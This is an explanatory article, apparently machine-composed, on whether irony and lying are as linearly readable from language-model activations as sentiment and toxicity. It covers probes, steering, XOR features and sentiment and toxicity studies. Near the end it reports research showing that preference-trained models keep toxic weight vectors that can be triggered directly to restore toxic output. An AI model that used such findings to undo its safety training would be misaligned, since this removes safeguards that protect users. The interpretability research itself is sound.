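# Are irony and insincerity as linearly readable in language models as sentiment and toxicity?

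## Surface concepts, pragmatic concepts and what "linearly readable" means

To predict text, a language model turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a long list of numbers, which it revises in stages. A concept is linearly readable if a weighted sum of those numbers can detect it. The usual examples are sentiment (whether a passage praises or complains) and toxicity (insulting, hateful or threatening language), which researchers can often detect this way. Both show largely in the choice of words, whereas irony, hints and lies depend on what a speaker means or believes. It is much less clear that a weighted sum can detect these as well as it detects sentiment and toxicity, and there are theoretical reasons to think that a mismatch between words and meaning is harder to read.

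A manager sincerely says "Great job" to an engineer who has just repaired a fault. She says it sarcastically to an engineer who has deleted the customer database, when both of them can see that the data is gone. She lies when she says it to a trainee whose work she thinks is poor, because she wants him to believe that it is good. Positive wording is a surface concept, a property of text that its words largely signal. Sarcasm and lying are pragmatic concepts, which depend on what a speaker means, intends or believes in a context.

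### Saying, meaning and believing

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called what a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, but the driver can infer that he thinks so, because his answer would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice held that hearers generally presume speakers are cooperative, which includes being relevant and not saying what they believe to be false. An implicature is what the hearer has to suppose the speaker thinks in order to keep that presumption. Working it out requires the conventional meaning of the words, the context and some background knowledge.

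Irony and lying both break the rule against saying what one believes to be false, but an ironist wants listeners to notice the mismatch between words and belief, while an ordinary liar needs to hide it. Grice distinguished breaking a rule blatantly from breaking it quietly, which is liable to mislead. In his example of irony, a man whose friend X has betrayed a business secret of his says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They can't think he believes this, so they look for something else he might mean and settle on the opposite.

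Verbal irony is openly saying something other than what one means. The definition dictionaries often give, saying the opposite of what one means, is too narrow. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, asked crowdworkers to put ironic tweets into plain words. One tweeter had earned 174 that month and announced a plan to buy a yacht. The plain version was "I am so poor", which is not the opposite of buying a yacht. Sarcasm is irony used to criticise or mock. Most studies treat it as a subset of irony, according to Zeng and Li (2022), in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing*, but most computational researchers use the two words interchangeably. A dataset's label is therefore a poor guide to which it contains.

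The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has still lied because he believed his statement was false, so detecting false statements is not the same as detecting lies. A speaker can also deceive without lying. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. The implicature is that she hasn't seen him, but she had a date with him the night before.

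Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Andreas Stokke drops that condition in his book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Insincerity* assesses. For Stokke, a liar says something she believes to be false and thereby proposes to make it common ground, meaning something the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation. His test case is the witness in *The Godfather* who denies in court ever having known a godfather, although everyone present knows better. Such a bald-faced lie is about as open as irony, but the witness wants his statement on the record, while an ironist does not want hers accepted. A speaker can also use irony to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man without a girlfriend who answers a suspicious friend with an ironic "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", hoping the friend will conclude that he has one.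 Philosophers who think a lie must be an assertion would not count this as lying, but the traditional definition does.

Insincerity in the broad sense means saying what one does not believe or mean, whether openly, as in irony, or covertly, as in lying and flattery. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly and would call an ironist sincere because she conveys what she really thinks. The broad sense is more useful for studying language models because it groups cases in which a speaker's words don't match their beliefs and leaves open whether a model represents those cases in the same way.

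Surface and pragmatic concepts are the ends of a scale. Sentiment moves toward the pragmatic end when someone is ironic. One of the tweets that Ghosh and colleagues collected calls pictures of a person holding dead animals "so flattering", and a reader who goes by the adjective gets the sentiment backwards. Sarcasm moves toward the surface end when it comes with verbal signals. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish irony markers, such as interjections and emoticons, which a writer can delete without losing the irony, from irony factors, such as the clash between a positive evaluation and a bad situation, which are essential to it. Their two expert annotators found both halves of the clash in 38.7% of 1,000 ironic tweets, counting hashtags and images. In the rest, the reader had to supply one half, as with "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)". Some phrases are ironic almost by convention. Zeng and Li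 cite a Chinese idiom, roughly "honorable people frequently forget things", that needs little context to come across as a dig.

A classifier could therefore do quite well on some sarcasm datasets from vocabulary alone. The labels are also suspect, because many datasets take them from writers' own hashtags. Zeng and Li report a study in which trained linguists judged, in the worst case, only 16% of tweets tagged #sarcasm to be unambiguously sarcastic.

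### How a weighted sum reads a concept

An activation is the vector of numbers, written h, that a model computes for one token at one layer. A layer is one stage of the revision described above. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then processes each token's vector separately. The activation for "job" can therefore contain information about a database deleted several sentences earlier. Anything computed from that activation needs this information to distinguish sarcasm from praise.

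A linear probe scores a concept as w·h + b. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight from w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b that sets the cut-off. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose two favourable reviews give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two hostile ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The favourable average is (4, 2) and the hostile average is (1, 3). Subtracting the hostile average from the favourable one gives (3, −1), the difference-of-means direction. With those weights, the favourable reviews score 8 and 12 and the hostile ones score 1 and −1, so b = −5 puts the cut-off midway between the two groups' average scores. A new review at (2, 0) scores 6 − 5 = 1 and counts as favourable.

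Logistic regression finds w and b differently. It converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With thousands of weights and often fewer examples, it can fit even meaningless labels perfectly, so researchers judge a probe on held-out examples, which are not used in the fitting.

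A different weakness of the difference of means is that it ignores how much examples vary within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 1), but the within-class variance is 8 for the first entry, perhaps because it also depends on the length of the review, and 1 for the second. The Fisher discriminant, a classical probe, corrects for this. When the entries vary independently, it divides each difference by the variance, which here gives weights of (0.25, 1), so it relies mostly on the second entry. If the values follow bell curves, the Fisher discriminant scores a random positive example above a random negative one 81% of the time, compared with 73% for the difference of means.

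That percentage, written as a number between 0 and 1, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. If two sarcastic remarks score 7 and 4 and two sincere ones score 5 and 1, three of the four sarcastic-sincere pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b does not affect it. A probe can therefore have a perfect AUROC on new text and still classify every remark as sarcastic because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

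Steering changes a model's activations by adding a direction to them while the model runs. Adding (3, −1) to the hostile review at (1, 2) gives (4, 1), and the probe's score rises from −4 to 6. Adding any probe's direction raises that probe's score by simple arithmetic, so the real test is whether the model then writes more favourable text. Researchers can also remove a direction, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, and see whether the concept disappears from the output.

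### Four tests of increasing strength

"Linearly readable" can stand for claims of very different strength. Four tests pull them apart.

1. Separation: a probe fitted on part of a dataset ranks the rest of that dataset correctly.
2. Transfer: the same probe, without refitting, works on a dataset that differs in source, topic or type.
3. Shared direction: a single direction does the work in all the datasets, as opposed to a different one in each.
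4. Intervention: adding or removing the direction changes the model's output as predicted.

Others have proposed similar distinctions. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a representation in a language model should count as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability, which roughly correspond to separation, transfer and intervention.

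A probe can pass the separation test by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. If a red mug is the only target object in a robot's training data, a probe for the target's position may instead be a probe for the position of red mugs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a language case from their own earlier work. Other researchers had built probes that seemed to tell true statements from false ones, using datasets with no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. With sarcasm, the obvious risk is that a probe detects vocabulary instead. A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only which words occur, shows how much of a probe's score requires no understanding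 of the speaker.

A probe can transfer well between two datasets even when the concept's direction differs between them, because the two directions can overlap. Suppose sarcastic and sincere tweets differ on average by (2, 0), and sarcastic and sincere film reviews by (1, 3). A probe with the tweets' weights will rank the reviews better than chance, since the reviews also differ somewhat in the first entry. But the two directions are 72 degrees apart, and the tweet probe gives no weight to the second entry, where sarcastic and sincere reviews differ most. Training one probe on both datasets would hide this, because it would blend the two directions and do tolerably on each dataset. A direction can also reverse its sign from one subject to another, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as a different way of encoding the concept. The angle between two fitted probes can be misleading, because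 with thousands of entries, many different weight vectors separate the same examples. It is more informative to compare how well a single direction does on every dataset with how well each dataset's own probe does.

A model may make little use of a direction even if that direction works everywhere. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tried a range of directions, from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means, for both probing and steering, holding constant the disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best nearer the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted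 the models toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

Other experiments measure the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features and switched off selected groups. Switching off features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. A little of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come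 from directions that barely affect what the model does.

Interventions need controls whether or not they appear to work. Almost any strong enough intervention changes a model's output, so a fair comparison includes a random direction with the same side effects. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown", the models' abstention rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had been unstable, compared with only 1 to 9 points for a random direction. A null result can mislead too. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations, yet small doses of steering produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. That rules out any sizeable benefit at those doses, but the model had given no truthful answers before steering either, so the trials could not have detected steering that made it less truthful.

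A direction that steers well may still detect poorly, as the weak AUROC of the difference of means shows. The predicted effect of steering must also be specific to the concept. Steering with a sarcasm direction should make a model's replies mocking while their wording stays positive. If the replies only become hostile, the direction encodes sentiment.

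## Why a mismatch between words and meaning could be harder to read

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their activations. If it holds for a concept, a weighted sum of the activations is the natural way to read that concept. Irony and lying are awkward to read this way because each is a mismatch between two things, and a weighted sum of two things can't in general show whether they match.

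### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has at least three senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish and connect in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, changing a concept always moves a representation in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones.

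Their argument concerns the last step of a model, where it computes the probability of each possible next word. The model represents the context x as a vector λ(x) and each word y as a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a weighted sum of the entries of λ(x). If the differences for all male-female pairs are parallel, the same weights work for every pair, up to a scale factor, so the subspace sense leads to the measurement sense. Park and colleagues also prove a related result for steering.

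The proof doesn't extend to irony or lying, because it defines a concept by pairs of words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead estimate directions from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. Sarcasm is harder still, since a sincere "Great job" and a sarcastic one use the same words.

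Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is testable only as a claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. It is false that all features are directions, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and the weaker claim that some features are directions is nearly impossible to refute. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object. If an engineer rewrites a model so that one entry of its activations is twice as large, the matching entry of the steering vector has to double, but the probe's weight has to halve. This may be one reason the best directions for probing and for steering can differ, as Sadeghi and Becker found.

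A weighted sum suits sentiment because the evidence from individual words can mostly be added together. Suppose "superb" is eight times as common in favourable reviews as in hostile ones, and "dull" is four times as common in hostile ones. If the two kinds of review are equally common and the words occur independently within each kind, a review containing both words is twice as likely to be favourable as hostile (8 ÷ 4). Taking logarithms in base 2 turns the division into a subtraction (3 − 2 = 1), so each word contributes a fixed amount to the total. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar link between log-odds and linear structure to explain why models trained to predict text develop concept directions.

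### Sarcasm and lying as arithmetic

Let v be the valence of a remark's wording, +1 for praise and −1 for blame, and let s be the valence of the situation, +1 for good and −1 for bad. Assume for now that the activation contains v and s as two separate entries and nothing else useful.

| Remark | v | s | v − s | v·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great job" after a repair | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| "Great job" after deleting the database | +1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
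| "You're hopeless" after deleting the database | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| "You're hopeless" after a repair, as a joke | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

If sarcasm is praise of something bad, only "Great job" after the deletion is sarcastic. The difference v − s exceeds 1 only in that case, so a probe with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of −1 classifies all four cases correctly. A bag-of-words classifier can sometimes detect sarcasm too. The survey *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024) gives "I love being ignored" as an example of explicit incongruity, in which the text contains both positive and negative words. A classifier can give "love" and "ignored" one point each and label a sentence sarcastic if it scores two.

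In most of the ironic tweets that Ghosh and colleagues examined, one half of the contrast was unstated and the reader had to infer it. If the unstated half is the situation, a probe can't supply it, whatever its weights. The model must already have inferred that the situation is bad by the layer the probe reads.

The problem changes if ironic blame of something good also counts. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) uses this symmetric definition, under which a text is sarcastic if its literal valence (v) and the valence that social norms would lead one to expect (s) have opposite signs. The label depends on the product v·s, which no weighted sum of v and s can reproduce. Changing praise to blame should raise the irony score after a repair but lower it after a deletion, whereas in a weighted sum a change in v has the same effect whatever s is.

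How much this lowers the probe's AUROC depends on the mix of examples. The score v − s is 0 for every sincere remark, 2 for ironic praise and −2 for ironic blame. If a tenth of the ironic remarks are ironic blame, the AUROC is 0.9, even though the probe ranks every one of those remarks below every sincere one. If sincere praise, sincere blame, ironic praise and ironic blame are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights, although a well-placed cut-off still classifies three of the four cases correctly.

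Lying has the same structure. Let a be +1 if a speaker affirms a statement and −1 if she denies it, and let b be +1 if she believes it and −1 if she disbelieves it. Setting aside the question of intent, she lies when a and b differ. A linear probe with weights p and q and a constant c gives these scores:

- affirming what she disbelieves (a lie): p − q + c
- denying what she believes (a lie): −p + q + c
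- affirming what she believes (honest): p + q + c
- denying what she disbelieves (honest): −p − q + c

The two lies' scores sum to 2c, and so do the two honest statements' scores. To separate lies from honest statements, the probe would have to score both lies above zero, which makes 2c positive, and both honest statements below zero, which makes 2c negative. No value of c satisfies both conditions.

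One can set ironic blame aside as rare, or as not really sarcasm, but one can't set denials aside when studying lies, because denying a truth is as much a lie as affirming a falsehood. A dataset can still hide the problem if every speaker in it affirms something, because a probe that detects disbelief in the proposition then separates lies from honest statements perfectly. On denials, the same probe ranks every lie below every honest statement, because a liar who denies something believes it. Negation creates a similar mismatch for truth, since a negated sentence is true only if the unnegated one is false. This may be part of why the truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested failed on negated sentences.

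### A model can compute the mismatch itself

These derivations assume that the activation contains only the ingredients of a mismatch. But models also apply nonlinear functions between layers, and two artificial neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise can compute the mismatch itself. If one receives v − s and the other s − v, their outputs sum to 2 when wording and situation clash and to 0 when they agree. If the model writes that sum into the activation along its own direction, a linear probe at any later layer can read irony as easily as sentiment. The extra direction need not exceed a layer's capacity, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) finds that the number of features a layer can store and make linearly accessible grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

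Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. Lee and colleagues recount that probes for black against white discs reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% by the fourth layer. A disc is "mine" if its colour matches the player whose turn it is. The model had stored this match directly, so plain colour had become the product of the match and whose turn it was, which is hard to read with a weighted sum. Concepts that look composite to people can therefore be basic for a model. A model that predicts how people reply to "Great job" would plausibly benefit from tracking sincerity in this way, because sarcastic and sincere remarks get different replies.

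A probe can also do the multiplication. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats linear probes as the simplest members of a family of polynomial probes. The next simplest are quadratic probes, which can multiply two weighted sums. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, the simplest quadratic probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of the Pythia model. A similar gap on irony would suggest that a model represents the wording and the situation but does not store the clash between them in a form that a linear probe can use.

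### Do models represent every mismatch?

A mismatch between two yes-or-no features is their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that models often make XORs linearly readable even when they have no obvious use for them. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, then probed LLaMA-2-13B for whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a feature with no apparent purpose. The probes were nearly perfect, as they were for every other pair of features he tried, and he conceded the point.

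This result may not hold for other models and features. A probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is present already gets 75% on a balanced XOR task, so only higher scores are evidence that the XOR is linearly readable. One commenter tested a different model on Amazon reviews, using the presence of "Alice" and the review's sentiment as the two features. Probes got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another commenter reported that probes on the small model Pythia-70m beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

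Commenters also disagreed about why a model would represent such XORs. Some XORs are useful. For example, a model can combine "not" with the truth of a sentence to compute whether the unnegated sentence is true. Others could be by-products of computing many things with the same neurons, so that a model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) supports the by-product explanation with a toy network trained to compute whether both inputs in each pair were active. A linear readout of the network's neurons can also recover any other logical function of the pair, including XOR, with some error. By the paper's truth table, however, reading the XOR requires weights at least twice as large as reading one of the inputs. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so it favours the inputs.

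Random nonlinear features can also make a lot of information linearly readable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that once networks were around 100 neurons wide, linear probes recovered two hidden variables about as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The variables accounted for about 99% of the variance in the trained network's activations, but only about 20% in the untrained one's. Marks's control is evidence against pure chance in his case, since shuffling LLaMA's weights removed the XOR signal. But a high probe score for irony would still not show whether irony accounts for much or little of the variance in the model's activations.

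How well a belief probe transfers between affirmations and denials depends heavily on how prominent the mismatch is relative to belief. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) splits an activation into parts that depend on one variable, on the other, and on their product. For lying, these are a belief part, an assertion part and a mismatch part. Suppose the parts are perpendicular and the mismatch part has ν times the variance of the belief part. The direction that separates belief from disbelief among affirmations then has a cosine of (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) with the one among denials, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With ν = 0.25 the cosine is 0.6, and a belief probe transfers tolerably. If the belief and mismatch parts are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and transfer falls to chance, which was Marks's worry about probes in general. He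 suggested that probes often transfer anyway because basic features are stronger than XORs such as mismatch, and his data gave some support to this.

For a lie probe, the cosine is negative (−0.6) because a lie either affirms something the speaker disbelieves or denies something the speaker believes. A lie probe fitted only on affirmations therefore scores honest denials as more likely to be lies than dishonest ones. Strong basic features help a truth probe transfer but hurt a lie probe, which transfers from affirmations to denials only if the mismatch feature is stronger than the belief feature.

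### Three predictions

Theory alone is not enough to predict whether irony and lying are harder to read than sentiment and toxicity. That depends on whether a model computes the mismatch and how strongly it represents the result, and the Othello model shows that a model can do both well enough for a probe to succeed. If the mismatch takes extra computation and the model represents it only weakly, experiments should find three things, provided that hashtags or stock phrases in the texts don't reveal the answer.

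A mismatch between words and meaning should become readable at later layers than word-based concepts, because the model has to represent both the words and the meaning before it can compare them. Experiments on controlled sentence pairs test this by measuring how well probes decode intent at successive layers. Lee and colleagues report that sentiment probes do best in the middle layers, so irony could peak only slightly after those layers rather than near the output.

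Probes for a mismatch between words and meaning should transfer to new data less well than probes for sentiment or toxicity, and sometimes do worse than chance. If either what the words say or what the speaker means hardly varies in the training data, a probe can learn to detect the other one instead of the mismatch. It can then fail on data where the relation between what it learned and the mismatch is reversed. Lie probes do often fail to transfer, although such a reversal is only one possible reason.

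Finally, a model may use several directions to represent irony or insincerity where it uses one for sentiment. Praise of something bad and blame of something good are each easy to separate from everything else, so a model could store them separately and never form a general representation of irony. It could do the same for lies that affirm and lies that deny. A probe trained on a mixture of these cases might still score well, but removing the direction for ironic praise would leave the model's handling of ironic blame largely intact.

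## Sentiment and toxicity: how well surface concepts are read

Sentiment sets a high standard for other concepts because a direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives also separates positive from negative film reviews. When that direction is removed, a model loses most of its ability to classify the reviews. Toxicity probes are less consistent, detecting insults and swearing well but having more trouble with implied hostility.

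### Finding a sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." They filled in two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, and collected the activations at the adjective. They then looked for a sentiment direction with five methods, including difference of means and logistic regression. Clustering and principal component analysis used no labels and looked for the main way the activations varied. Distributed alignment search learned the direction along which swapping activations between a positive and a negative review most changed the model's answer.

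In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these directions had a cosine of at least 0.73, while none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The methods without labels probably succeeded because little except sentiment varied in the template, so ordinary text is a harder test. The team used each direction to score words from web pages, then had GPT-4 label the sentiment of the words with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores. Depending on the method used to find the direction, 78% to 89% of the labels matched its predictions.

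To test whether models use the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They ran Pythia-1.4b on one phrase, but replaced the part of its activation along the sentiment direction with the part from the other phrase. This reversed the model's classification 53.5% of the time with the direction from distributed alignment search, 17.4% with the difference of means, and 0.6% with a random direction. The gap between the first two is unsurprising, since distributed alignment search optimises for this kind of effect.

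The researchers had the larger Pythia-2.8b label Treebank reviews as positive or negative, and kept only reviews with a comma that it labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 1%. Guessing gives 50%, so without the sentiment direction the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. The remaining 24% must depend on information outside that direction.

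### Sentiment at commas

Removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the whole effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have added it. Replacing each comma's entire activation with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything at the commas that helped with this task lay along the sentiment direction.

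The same thing happened in short stories where one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping the information only at the words before the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and swapping it only at the commas weakened that preference by 37%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each statement, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases they ended.

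Most of the evidence for sentiment is in individual words, but the model combines it into a summary of the clause, so its representation of sentiment is not lexical in the sense of a score attached to each word. The model also accounts for negation rather than only adding up word scores. In phrases such as "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2 small. By the tenth layer, the sentiment score of the negated word had flipped in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how the researchers found the sentiment direction.

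Negation requires the same kind of multiplication as irony. The model evidently does this multiplication between layers and writes the result along the sentiment direction. But an explicit word such as "never" signals negation in the text, while the clue to irony is often unstated.

### Which layers carry sentiment and emotion

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of film reviews, probes on the last token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Probes that used all the tokens usually did better. In the 8-billion model, a logistic regression on the mean, maximum and minimum of all the tokens' activations scored 96.1% on Treebank reviews at layer 3 of 32, while the best last-token probe scored 95.3%, at layer 14. The comma experiments suggest that this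 is because the last token has to collect information already available at earlier tokens.

The best probe on the same model scored 86.9% at classifying six emotions in tweets, using layer 0, the first layer. The model has hardly begun to combine words at that layer, so a probe that pools all the tokens is close to a bag-of-words classifier. Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and fine-tuned models but not with a bag-of-words baseline, so it is unclear how much of this score depends on more than vocabulary.

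Their headline result is a gain of up to 14% over prompting on positive and negative reviews, but the gain varies widely by model and task. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the best probe beat the best prompt by 20 to 25 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 1 to 3 points on reviews but 31 points on emotions. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from at least 6,000 labelled examples, while the prompts contained a few at most. Still, a model's stated answer can be a poor guide to what its activations contain. When told to reason step by step, the smallest model did no better than guessing on reviews, although a probe could read the answer from its activations 94% of the time.

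Other researchers had found emotions in the middle layers instead of the first ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to prompts and datasets. They used the same collection of tweets and probed the last token of Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt contained only the tweet, accuracy peaked at 57% in the early layers and then declined. Adding a request for the emotion raised accuracy to 81% in the later layers, presumably because predicting the next word then depended on the emotion. A wordier version of the same request lowered the peak to 58%. A low probe score may therefore mean that the prompt didn't lead the model to carry the concept to the probed token, which could easily happen with sarcasm too.

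The emotion directions themselves transferred very well. Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted them from texts that a language model had written to evoke one emotion each, then used them to pick which of two texts from another dataset expressed that emotion. They were at most 3.5 points less accurate than directions extracted from that dataset itself, and often a few points more accurate. Both sets of accuracies come from whichever layer worked best, which inflates them somewhat but equally.

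### Sentiment across tones and audiences

Positive and negative reviews usually differ in topic and style as well as sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, removed most of these differences by having GPT-4o write up 221 events in matched pairs. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation, which goes smoothly in one text of each pair and causes delays in the other. Each event has eight pairs, one for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers).

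For each event and style, the researchers subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive text to get a sentiment difference. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared direction, then tested it on 33 other events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The average difference on the new events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared direction. But for a typical single pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

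These figures are compatible because averaging cancels most of what is specific to each pair. Suppose each pair's difference consists of 1 unit along the shared direction and 2 units along an unrelated direction of its own. The shared direction then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of each squared length. When 100 such differences are averaged, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving about 0.2 units, and the average has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared direction. A probe can work well on this 20% share because even a small difference is enough if it is consistent across pairs.

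Some of the remainder depends on tone and audience. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify which tone a sentiment difference came from, beating the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 points. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. Erasing the three directions that best captured tone, or the three that best captured audience, cut their measures of that information to 46–64% of the original level, while erasing three random directions had almost no effect. The 70% to 83% outside the shared direction is an upper limit on what varies with usage, since some of it must reflect the particular event and wording.

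Tone also seems to be separable from sentiment when a model writes. Adding a tone component to Llama's activations changed the tone of its sentences, but 150 of 152 kept the requested sentiment. Even sentiment is thus a strong shared direction plus adjustments for tone, rather than exactly one direction. The study tested only sincere tones, so it didn't show whether ironic praise would be another such adjustment or would reverse the shared direction.

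### Toxicity before and after training

Toxicity was an early test of what preference training does inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe to the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 labelled comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. How good that is depends on the share of toxic comments. If only a tenth were toxic, labelling every comment harmless would be 90% accurate. The words closest to the probe's direction were mostly obscenities.

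The researchers then searched the model's weights for vectors that point the same way as the probe. The model adds each of these vectors to its activations when the corresponding neuron fires. Some of these toxic vectors promoted swear words, and others promoted sexual terms or insults like "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Next, the researchers used pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to train the model to prefer the harmless ones, a method called direct preference optimisation. The average toxicity score of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid the activations that trigger these vectors, and the researchers could make it toxic again by triggering the vectors directly.

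This account was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) changed only the neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe to their values after DPO, and this produced 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity across four models. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons, including many that push away from toxicity. The probes were still over 91% accurate on every model, so a direction can be easy to read even when many neurons contribute to it.

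Toxicity probes also detect more than English swear words. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. It selects at most ten features that fire more often on toxic English text, and flags a text if any of them fires anywhere in it. In English, this simple rule reached an F1 score above 0.90, where F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. The same features also worked well on Russian and French, so they cannot depend only on English vocabulary, but they worked much less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

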